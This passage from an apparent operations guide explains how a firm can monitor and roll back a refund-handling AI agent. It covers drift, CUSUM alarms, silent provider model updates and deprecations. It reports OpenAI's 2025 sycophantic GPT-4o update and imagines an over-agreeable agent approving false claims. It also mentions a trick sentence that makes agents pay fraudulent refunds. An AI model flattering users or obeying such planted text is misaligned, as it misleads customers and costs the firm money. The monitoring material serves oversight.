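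The study can't show that AI caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could also explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

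A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors did no worse either, although three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

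The two studies used different measures, and their results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding something, and the Polish figures with a fall as small as a tenth. The refund firm should therefore test for loss of skill rather than assume that it will or won't happen.

If refund reviewers lost skill in the same proportion as the Polish doctors, about a fifth, their catch rate would drop from 90% to 71%. If the firm then fell back while the agent had a 5% error rate, reviewers would miss 58 wrong refunds a week instead of 20. That is more than the 40 a week that went out at Level 3 before the fault, even though the firm would spend 127 more hours a week on review.

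### The engineering case against fallback

Some engineers think a rarely used fallback is worse than none. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never builds one. A fallback is hard to test because the conditions that trigger it are hard to reproduce. Its faults can go unnoticed for months or years, and it runs only when something else has already gone wrong. The fallback method is also worse than the main one, or the company would use it all the time.

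His example is an outage at Amazon's retail website around 2001. The site had started showing shipping speeds for every product, and its database couldn't keep up with the requests. Engineers added a cache to each web server to store copies of the answers, so that fewer requests reached the database. If a cache failed, its server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and warehouses worldwide stopped work because they used the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have removed the shipping speeds from the site.

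A refund agent at Level 3 is like those caches because it handles 4,000 requests a week that would otherwise go to a small staff. If it fails, a fallback sends all of them to people who normally check 200.

Gabrielson recommends making the main system more reliable, or letting it fail visibly so that the sender can retry the request. Better reliability would help the refund firm too. But an agent that misreads tracking codes doesn't fail visibly, and retrying would produce the same wrong refund, so the firm needs another way to handle the requests or a way to stop them.

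A short pause is a workable option. After three days, about 1,714 requests would be waiting, and reviewers could clear them at Level 1 in 57 hours. A pause needs no extra staff on the first day and gives the firm time to find some, but if it lasts too long, the customers' messages also become a problem.

Gabrielson advises using an essential fallback as often as possible in normal operation, so that it becomes as dependable as the main system. Weber and Taneja's design does this by having the slower reasoning path handle unusual cases every day, which keeps it in working order. A promotion can go ahead only after a check confirms that the version that would take the work back still runs with its model, prompt and tools.

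### Drills and the holdback

The refund firm can keep Level 1 in daily use through the holdback, which also serves as its comparison group. If 200 late-delivery requests a week stay at Level 1, the firm regularly uses the approval screen and the gateway rule. If five reviewers share those requests, each gets 40 approvals a week, or 80 minutes of practice. The extra review takes about 6 hours a week and costs roughly $9,900 a year.

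That may not be enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI was the cause, regular practice didn't prevent the loss. The firm should therefore test the reviewers by planting errors in the holdback and tracking how many they catch. The holdback also doesn't give anyone practice in handling a request from scratch. Keeping 20 of the 200 requests at Level 0 would provide that practice and take 2 more hours a week.

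The holdback can't test capacity either, because it uses only 5% of the queue. Amazon's fallback also worked well under light load. To test capacity, the firm needs a drill in which the whole queue returns to Level 1 for a day. Reviewing that day's requests, about 571 of them, would take 18 more hours than usual, which would cost about $540. AWS recommends rehearsing a rollback every quarter, because one that nobody has run for six months may no longer work. Quarterly fallback drills would cost about $2,200 a year. Handling the whole queue by hand for a day would take 75 extra hours and cost about $2,300, so doing that once a year may be enough.

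The firm should hold the drill on a busy day and tell only the people who need to know, because a drill on a quiet day with a month's notice would be too easy. It should measure how long the first reviewer takes to start and how many requests are still waiting in the evening. It should also check that the agent's old tokens have stopped working and that someone can hold the day's payments before they reach the bank.

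Together, the holdback and the quarterly drills cost about $12,000 a year, or 6% of the roughly $198,000 that Level 3 saves. A real fallback could last for weeks, though, and reviewers who can manage one day of overtime can't keep it up for a month. Keeping four people idle in case the firm needs them would cost about as much as Level 3 saves. Those four people instead need other work that can wait, and a manager who has agreed in advance to release them.

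## Data drift after a promotion

The refund firm promoted its late-delivery queue because the agent did well on a few months of requests. The firm can freeze the agent, but customers' requests and the outside systems the agent consults can still change. Data drift is a change over time in the cases an agent receives, and concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same case. The table gives an example of each kind of change that could affect the queue.

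| Change | Refund example |
| --- | --- |
| Different cases arrive | A postal strike leaves parcels in a depot, and customers claim for parcels that have no delivery date yet |
| The mix of cases shifts | International parcels, on which the agent makes more mistakes, grow from 10% of requests to 30% |
| The right answer changes | The firm starts paying refunds when a parcel is three days late instead of five |
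| Something changes upstream | The delivery company starts recording delivery times in UTC instead of local time |

If x is the case and y is the right answer, data drift is a change in P(x) and concept drift is a change in P(y|x). *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review for radiologists, uses the term covariate shift for a change in the inputs, such as an ageing patient population. When a hospital revises its diagnostic rules, the result is concept drift. The review also describes prior probability shift, in which some answers become more common, as a disease does in an epidemic. At the refund firm, a storm could cause this shift by making more claims valid.

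A new refund policy can sharply raise an agent's error rate even though the agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 weekly requests concern parcels that are four days late, and the new policy allows refunds for them. An agent still following the old policy refuses them all, so its error rate rises from 1% to about 6%. But the firm makes this change itself, so it can update the agent's instructions on the same day.

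### Upstream changes

The switch to UTC is much easier to miss. A parcel that reaches a New York customer at 9 p.m., four days late, now has the next day's date and appears to be five days late. The agent compares the dates and applies the five-day rule correctly, but it pays a refund that the firm doesn't owe. The lookup succeeds and the date is in the usual format, so no error appears in any log. A reviewer who checks the refund against the same order record will approve it, so the correction rate may not rise even at Level 1. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the record with an independent source, such as the time on the driver's photo.

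Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that updating the documents an AI feature retrieves can also change its behaviour, without any visible change to the software around it.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a real example in the software that connects AI agents to the code-hosting site GitHub. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both let an agent create a repository by giving only its name, but version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. If the operator went back to version 1.3, an agent that sent the same instruction would expose the code. In other tools they tested, the behaviour changed while the relevant description that the agent reads stayed the same, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the change.

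Changes to tools are common. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the release histories of 515 public tool servers for AI agents. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Many of these changes were probably harmless, and a firm's internal systems may change less often.

Agents are much better at noticing when a tool reports an error than when it returns a wrong answer. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in simulated tasks for six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when the tool worked properly, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values by chance.

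Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, found lower rates in e-commerce tasks when they replaced correct values with wrong ones, such as a neighbouring product category. Ten models noticed the error and tried to act on it in only 21% to 34% of cases. They completed 72% to 83% of tasks when given the correct value and 28% to 40% when given the wrong one. Agents in this test could get the correct value by calling the tool again, but the refund agent would get the same UTC date from the delivery company's system every time.

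In Kraishan's trials, which covered only two models, telling the agent to check every tool result made no difference to detection. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a separate checking step helped agents notice more errors, but they completed only modestly more tasks. The refund firm could instead look up twenty old orders every morning and compare the results with saved copies. This would reveal the delivery company's switch to UTC only if the company had converted its old records too.

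### More errors with the same accuracy

The overall error rate can rise even if the agent is as accurate as ever on each type of case. It is the average of the error rates for each type, weighted by how common the type is:

overall error rate = sum of (share of requests × error rate) over all types

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of domestic requests wrong and 5.5% of international ones, which often involve customs delays and a second delivery company. Then the firm starts advertising abroad.

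| | Domestic requests | Domestic errors | International requests | International errors | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 3,600 | 18 | 400 | 22 | 1% |
| After | 2,800 | 14 | 1,200 | 66 | 2% |

Suppose a shift towards harder cases doubles errors from 40 a week to 80. A manager who saw only the total might blame the agent and restore an earlier prompt, which would do nothing about the cause. A shift towards easier cases can hide a real decline in the agent's performance.

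Since the order record shows the destination, the firm could return only international parcels to Level 1. Reviewing all 1,200 would take about 38 more staff hours a week, or $1,140. Reviewers who caught 90% of the errors would stop about 59 wrong refunds, saving at most about $1,200 at $20 each. The review would barely cover its cost, so the firm might reasonably accept the higher error rate or improve the agent's handling of customs delays instead.

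### Fewer labels after promotion

At Level 1, a reviewer approves, changes or rejects each of the agent's proposals, so every request gets a label. At Level 3 with a 5% sample, only 200 of the 4,000 weekly requests get one. The promotion therefore removes 95% of the labels that could be used to check whether it is still justified.

For simplicity, this example assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they found 40 errors in 4,000 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would be about 0.7% to 1.4%. If they found 2 errors in 200, it would be about 0.1% to 3.6%, which is too wide to distinguish the original 1% from the 2% that followed the advertising campaign. At 2%, reviewers would find an average of four errors a week instead of two, but they would find four or more in one week out of seven even if the rate were still 1%.

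The problem is worse for a single type of case. Before the campaign, the weekly sample contains about 20 international requests and one error, so the firm would need months to learn whether the agent's accuracy on them had changed. The sample must also include refused claims. If reviewers looked only at payments, they would never see the 200 customers the agent wrongly refused under the old policy.

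Holding back 200 requests at Level 1 nearly doubles the number of labels, to 390 a week, but comparing those requests with the promoted ones won't reveal drift that affects both groups.

### Monitoring without labels

The firm can also watch signals that don't require anyone to judge a refund. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) suggests tracking which tools an agent calls, in what order and with what values, and how often people intervene. Each signal misses different kinds of drift.

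| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of requests | More international parcels, or parcels with no delivery date | A new refund policy, or wrong dates in the order record |
| Pattern of tool calls | Repeated lookups after a data field has moved | A wrong value in the usual format |
| Escalation rate | More cases that the agent can't finish | Mistakes that the agent makes without any sign of doubt |
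| Reversed refunds | Errors that staff or a bank later corrected | Errors that nobody has found, and recent ones |
| Complaints | Underpayments and wrong refusals | Overpayments, because customers rarely complain about them |

The request mix is the most useful signal for the advertising campaign. If the firm measured the error rate for each type of parcel at Level 1, it can estimate the new overall rate from the order records alone: 70% × 0.5% + 30% × 5.5% = 2%. The estimate is available as soon as the mix changes, but it is correct only if each type's error rate has stayed the same.

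None of the signals in the table would reliably catch the switch to UTC, because customers who receive an undeserved refund don't complain and the agent makes the same tool calls as before. The share of claims that the agent pays might reveal it. If the agent normally pays 80% of claims, chance moves the weekly figure by little more than one percentage point in either direction, so a rise to 86% would stand out within a week. But a storm could cause the same rise, so someone still has to examine a few of the extra payments to see whether the firm owed them.

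### The cumulative sum

Small increases in the error rate are hard to see in any one week, but they add up. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for detecting them, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in 1954. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this family of methods for monitoring language models and suggests tracking human corrections or the error rate in a subgroup.

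The refund firm expects about 2 errors in a weekly sample of 200 when the error rate is 1%, and wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%, or 4 errors a week. It chooses a number between the two, 3, and subtracts it from each week's count:

1. The score starts at 0.
2. Each week, the firm adds the number of errors in the sample and subtracts 3.
3. If the result is below 0, the score goes back to 0.
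4. If the score reaches 5, the firm investigates.

In this example, the advertising campaign changes the mix at the start of week 4.

| Week | Errors in the sample | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 + 5 − 3 = 5 | 5, alarm |

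The highest weekly count is 5, so no single week looks alarming. The method is closely related to Wald's sequential test, which the firm could use to decide on the promotion. Unlike in that test, this method's score never falls below 0, so excellent results in the spring don't delay an alarm in the autumn.

With these settings, a false alarm occurs about once in four years if the error rate stays at 1%. If the rate rises to 2%, the alarm comes after about five weeks on average, by which time the agent has made about 200 extra errors. A simpler rule, to investigate after any week with seven or more errors, has a similar false-alarm rate but takes about nine weeks to detect the same rise. For a sudden fault, such as the changed tracking codes that raised the error rate to 5%, the firm should keep its three-day trigger, because the weekly score is updated only at the end of the week.

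Five weeks of samples contain about 1,000 reviewed refunds. At Level 1 the firm would have that many in under two days, but false alarms would also come 20 times as often unless it raised the threshold.

The method is slow to detect a change smaller than the one the firm planned for. At an error rate of 1.4%, reviewers find an average of 2.8 errors a week, fewer than the 3 that the firm subtracts, and the alarm takes about 21 weeks to go off. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on how agents can safely reuse stored reasoning, cites a warning from earlier work that a badly tuned cumulative sum can take longer to detect a change than to give a false alarm.

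The firm could also run a cumulative sum on a signal that needs no labels, such as the share of claims paid. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies the method to unusual behaviour while an agent is working. But every additional score adds false alarms. Five independent scores with the settings above would produce a false alarm about every nine months.

### How often deployed models degrade

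In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found that performance got worse with age in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. This is the best-known figure, but it comes from older kinds of models. The researchers trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data and tested it on later data, repeating this for thousands of simulated deployment dates.

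The 91% includes models that got worse only gradually, and all the models predicted numbers rather than taking actions, so it doesn't mean that 91% of deployed models fail. The more useful finding for the refund firm is that data drift didn't reliably predict the decline. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues conclude that an organisation can't explain failures or decide when to check a model from data drift alone. A change in the request mix is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but the agent may become less accurate even if the mix stays the same.

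Few published studies, if any, have followed language-model agents through months of real work. Rath reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in agents that drift, but the figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested real models and found that success on a tool-using task fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero within sixteen steps. That decline occurred within one long task, whereas the refund agent starts afresh with each short request. The firm cannot use either study to predict how much worse its agent is likely to be in a year, so its own reviewed samples are better evidence.

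### Do general-purpose models drift less?

An AI agent may drift less than an older classifier, partly because it doesn't depend on last year's refunds in the same way. A classifier learns a fixed relationship from past cases and may fail on new kinds of complaint. A language model can apply the written policy to a complaint about a postal strike even if no earlier customer mentioned one.

General ability can help an agent with unfamiliar cases, but it can't supply information the agent doesn't have. If nobody gives the agent the new refund policy, it will keep applying the old one. *PolicyBank* (2026) examined customer-service tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and traced some of the failures to gaps in the written policy rather than a lack of ability. Even a more capable model will get the wrong answer from a wrong delivery date if it has no reason to doubt the date.

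General-purpose models also adapt to new tools less well than the argument implies. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to rewrite 123 tool servers to imitate real updates, then tested 12 language models on them. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The updates were simulated, and both models now have successors that may cope better. Removing redundant tools had a negligible effect, so the result depends on what the developers change.

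Adaptability can also make a fault harder to notice. When a delivery company changes its tracking codes, a simple program that doesn't recognise them may stop with an error, and the firm learns of the change within minutes. A language model may guess what the new codes mean and carry on. This avoids an interruption if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the model keeps issuing refunds based on misread codes, without an error to alert the firm.

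## Changes to the model behind the agent

The refund agent's error rate can rise because its requests have changed or because a different model is answering the same requests. Most firms rent a model from a provider, which runs it on its own servers and can alter or withdraw it. The model behind the agent can change in four ways.

| Event | What happens | Warning to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
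| Chosen upgrade | The firm switches to a newer model | As much as it wants |
| Forced upgrade | The provider retires the version the firm uses | Usually two to six months |
| Moved alias | The provider points an existing name at a newer version | A release announcement, at best |
| Silent update | The provider changes the served system without disclosing a version and a date | None |

If the firm chooses to upgrade, it can start the new model at Level 1. It can do the same in a forced upgrade if the notice is long enough. But if an alias is moved to a different model, or the model is updated silently, the changed model keeps the permission given to the old one. At Level 3, a system the firm had never tested would then issue most refunds unchecked.

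### What can change under one name

A model's name usually refers to a whole served system, of which the model is only one part. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the system around it. The first two rows below cover the model, and the rest cover the system.

| Layer | What the provider may change | Possible effect on the refund agent |
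| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Different decisions on any kind of request |
| Numerical precision | How many digits the servers keep for each number | Occasional slips in dates or amounts |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message | Shorter replies that leave out why a claim failed |
| Safety classifiers | Filters that block some requests or answers | A refusal when a customer's late parcel contained kitchen knives |
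| Routing | Which server or variant of the model handles a request | Worse answers for some customers only |
| Retrieval | How the system finds documents for the model | An old refund policy in place of the current one |

The provider can also change which tools the model may use or how much computing it spends on each answer. And a chat website may behave differently from the API, the interface other software uses to call the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found a large difference between the two when xAI's Grok 4 scored a pseudo-scientific text. In October 2025, the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times. A change to the website's system prompt is a likely cause, since a post citing people inside xAI mentioned one. xAI documented neither that change nor a new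 version.

A firm that tries out a model on a chat website therefore learns little about how the same model will behave in its agent.

### What providers disclose

In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on 29 questions about how they document changes after release. They also scored seven hosts (companies that serve other developers' models) on four separate questions. The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

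| What the provider offers | Providers |
| --- | --- |
| Names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A published map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served system is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

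OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, doesn't specify which snapshot produced its results. It gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07.

One person scored all the providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score independently, so another rater might reach somewhat different totals. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The scores measure what outsiders can see, so a low score doesn't mean a provider changes its models more often or tests them less carefully.

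If the refund firm has tested its snapshot on its own refunds, it doesn't need the provider's safety results to match that snapshot. It still needs to know when the snapshot changes, and it can't learn the provider's plans from its own tests.

#### One name, ten releases

An alias can stay the same while the model behind it changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced the name deepseek-chat in May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months, or about one every nine weeks. DeepSeek published release notes, but a firm that never read them would have seen the same name throughout.

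At that pace, the firm could hardly gather enough evidence about billing disputes. If a promotion needed six weeks of clean cases, the firm could rely on the result for only about three weeks before the next model arrived.

A version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same either. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a study of an agent's decision-making, was using DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash when the provider redirected that name to a newer model on September 19, 2026. The old name, which had been on DeepSeek's list of models on September 6, was no longer there, and responses were labelled "deepseek-flash". Earlier that month, a command that had shortened the model's reasoning in August had begun to lengthen it. The researchers excluded the results from after the switch, but a refund firm would already have paid customers based on such results.

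### What pinning secures

Pinning means calling a snapshot by its exact name instead of using an alias. Anthropic recommended this for production in 2025, when it typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of that snapshot's release.

The firm can't always tell from a model's name whether it is a snapshot, so it has to check the provider's documentation for each model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for a dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in model names starting with the 4.6 generation.

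Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration of the model behind a pinned name. It doesn't promise the same for the servers around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each piece of text from the model's probabilities. Anthropic expects changes there to cause only occasional, minor differences in behavior, but says they are the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently.

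Researchers may have met such a case with one of OpenAI's dated snapshots. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. Its main measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in each of eight identical runs in June. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, and the study concludes that OpenAI silently updated the model. But a change to the servers would look the same from outside. The zeros might also mean that the answer format had changed and the researchers' software could no longer read the answers. Whatever the cause, using the same named snapshot didn't guarantee the same results a month later.

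The choice of host matters too. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Six of the seven hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined don't disclose the numerical precision at which they run a model. One of those six, Groq, also automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. The host Replicate offers the strongest form of pinning in the sample, labeling each deployment with a hash. A customer who records the hash can later confirm that the deployment is identical to the one they tested.

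The firm could go further and run a downloadable model on its own machines, where no provider can change the model. It would then have to maintain the servers and fix any security problems itself, and the most capable models are often not available for download. For a task as simple as handling late deliveries, a less capable model might be good enough.

### When a pinned version retires

An agent can use a snapshot only until the provider retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, and OpenAI plans to shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot after 16 months. The minimum notice periods below were in force in late 2026.

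| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, general models | 6 months | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: October 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 cyber preview: November 5, 2026 to February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, public models | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: September 30 to November 30, 2026 |

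Providers can shorten these periods. In August 2025, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice in *Model Deprecations*. By December 2026, it promised 60 days in *Model deprecations*. OpenAI makes an exception to its minimums when safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. In October 2026, it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, without stating on its retirement page whether the exception applied. A developer on the OpenAI community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

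Sixty days is too short to repeat the refund firm's ten-week rollout. If the replacement isn't ready for Level 3 in time, the firm can run it at Level 1, which costs about $3,800 more a week.

The firm can avoid most of this cost by starting early. Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually about a year after release. For Claude Opus 5.5, that date is September 22, 2027, so the firm could begin testing a successor in spring 2027.

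After the provider retires the old snapshot, the firm can't roll back to it if the replacement does badly. The firm can still lower the agent's autonomy level or try another model.

If the firm hasn't switched models by the retirement date, its requests fail with an error message. The failure is visible, but staff would have to handle the whole queue by hand. The firm might gain time by moving to another host, because hosts can set their own retirement schedules. Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. But a new host may use different filters or precision, so the firm would have to test the agent there too.

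### When a change goes wrong

Three published accounts explain how providers made their own systems worse by accident. In each case, the provider had tested the changes beforehand.

#### A model that agreed too much

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

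OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

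OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. The update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, and the model kept the same name through all of them.

An agent that had become too agreeable would probably approve more false claims. Complaints would fall and customers' ratings would rise, so the refund firm would get the same misleading signals as OpenAI did. Only reviewers who compared refunds with the delivery records would see the error.

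#### Faults in the servers

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three server faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025 without changing the models' weights.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. When it began on August 5, it affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. If a customer's first request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. On Amazon's Bedrock, the share never exceeded 0.18%, so how often the bug affected customers of the same model depended heavily on the host.

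The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's software calculated the probability of each possible next piece of text at one precision, while the chips did some steps at another. The results sometimes differed on which piece was most likely, and the most likely piece could be dropped from the options. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for one case of this problem. In August 2025, it fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug. This bug appeared only under certain loads and settings, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

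Anthropic normally tests changes on a small group of users first. Its tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The first fault lasted a month before the company deployed a fix.

The refund firm would probably have missed it too. Suppose the agent made errors on 1% of late-delivery refunds on the right servers and 5% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, the overall error rate would rise to 1.03%. Even if the share of requests on the wrong servers had stayed at the worst hour's 16% for weeks, the error rate would have been only 1.64%, or about one extra error in the weekly sample of 200.

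#### Faults in the software around the model

In 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes, none of which touched the API:

- From March 4 to April 7, the software asked the model to reason less by default, because long pauses had made the screen appear frozen. Anthropic told users about this change.
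- From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests.
- From April 16 to 20, an instruction limited final answers to 100 words in most cases. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later included one on which performance fell by 3%.

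These changes also affected Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A refund firm that built its agent with the toolkit could have been affected even if it had pinned the model, but calling the model directly would have avoided the changes. The firm should therefore also freeze the version of any toolkit it uses and test toolkit updates like any other change.

### What happens when the model changes

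Even when the firm chooses the new model itself, a model that performs better on average may not be better at every task. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) tested seven Claude models on 25 fixed prompts, running each prompt three to five times. The tasks covered login functions, checks on input data, and output in a fixed format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data.

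The login and database functions stayed stable from model to model, but the results of the JSON tasks varied. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. When some data was missing, three newer models returned an empty record where an older model had returned a full one. Returning an empty record may have been the right, cautious choice, but software that expects a full record could still fail.

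The researchers call this an exploratory test. They ran it by hand on Claude's website, where they couldn't fix the model version or settings. They report that Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all tests one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. Chance could also explain it, since a model that fails a test 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of passing it five times in a row.

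A newer version of a model can perform worse than the one before it. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models keep the small tests that programmers write inside a program's documentation. In Python code, Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again.

The debate over such changes goes back to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Chishti and colleagues recount that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as evidence that the model had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this change in behaviour didn't show a loss of ability, because the June version had often added formatting marks around its code and the test counted that as a failure without checking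 whether the code itself was correct.

They were right about ability, but a firm whose software reads the model's output also depends on the output's format. If a new model works out the right amount but writes "$20.00 refund" where the payment tool requires "20.00", the payment fails.

A negative flip, a term from earlier research cited by Chishti and colleagues, is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old refund agent makes 40 errors in a week of 4,000 requests. The new one corrects 28 of them but makes 20 new ones, so it makes 32 in total. The error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, but 20 customers a week now get a wrong refund that the old agent would have got right. If those 20 are all orders with several parcels, the firm should keep that segment at Level 1 for now. The firm can find negative flips only by running both models on the same requests.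 In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) likewise advise teams to retest every prompt whenever the model changes.

### Why providers keep changing their systems

Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Providers also change the systems around their models to make answers faster or cheaper, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort. Anthropic denies ever reducing a model's quality because of high demand. None of the nine providers in the scorecard lets outsiders confirm what it is serving, so they can't verify such a claim for any of them.

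Providers may also make changes with little notice for security reasons. If someone discovers a sentence that tricks refund agents into paying false claims, the provider may want to update its filters for every customer at once, before other fraudsters learn of it. Firms with a pinned model also benefit from the better filter, because it is outside the model. A detailed announcement in advance would help the fraudsters. OpenAI's exception for safety concerns allows it to retire a model quickly for similar reasons.

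The same filter can block honest customers. If it stopped 20 genuine late-delivery requests a week, staff would spend less than three extra hours on them, at a cost of about $80. If it also stopped the trick from producing 100 false $20 refunds a week, it would save the firm $2,000 a week, so the firm should want the update even if it arrives without warning.

Once the filter is running, the provider no longer has the same reason for secrecy. It can publish the date and the kind of component it changed without describing the trick, and Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring such disclosure. The firm could then compare refunds from before and after that date, instead of having to work out from its own data whether anything had changed.

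## Detecting an unannounced model change

If a provider changes a model without announcing it, the refund firm can find out only from the model's outputs. It can save a set of outputs when it promotes the agent, collect new ones later with the same prompts and settings, and compare them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The test assumes that the old and new outputs come from the same probability distribution, and rejects this only if the samples differ by more than chance would plausibly allow.

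The firm has to collect its baseline sample before the model changes. If it waits until customers complain, the sample may already come from the changed model.

### Why one changed answer proves nothing

A language model usually picks each token, or piece of text, at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. At a temperature setting of zero it should always pick the most likely token, but its answers can still vary because the server handles requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation.

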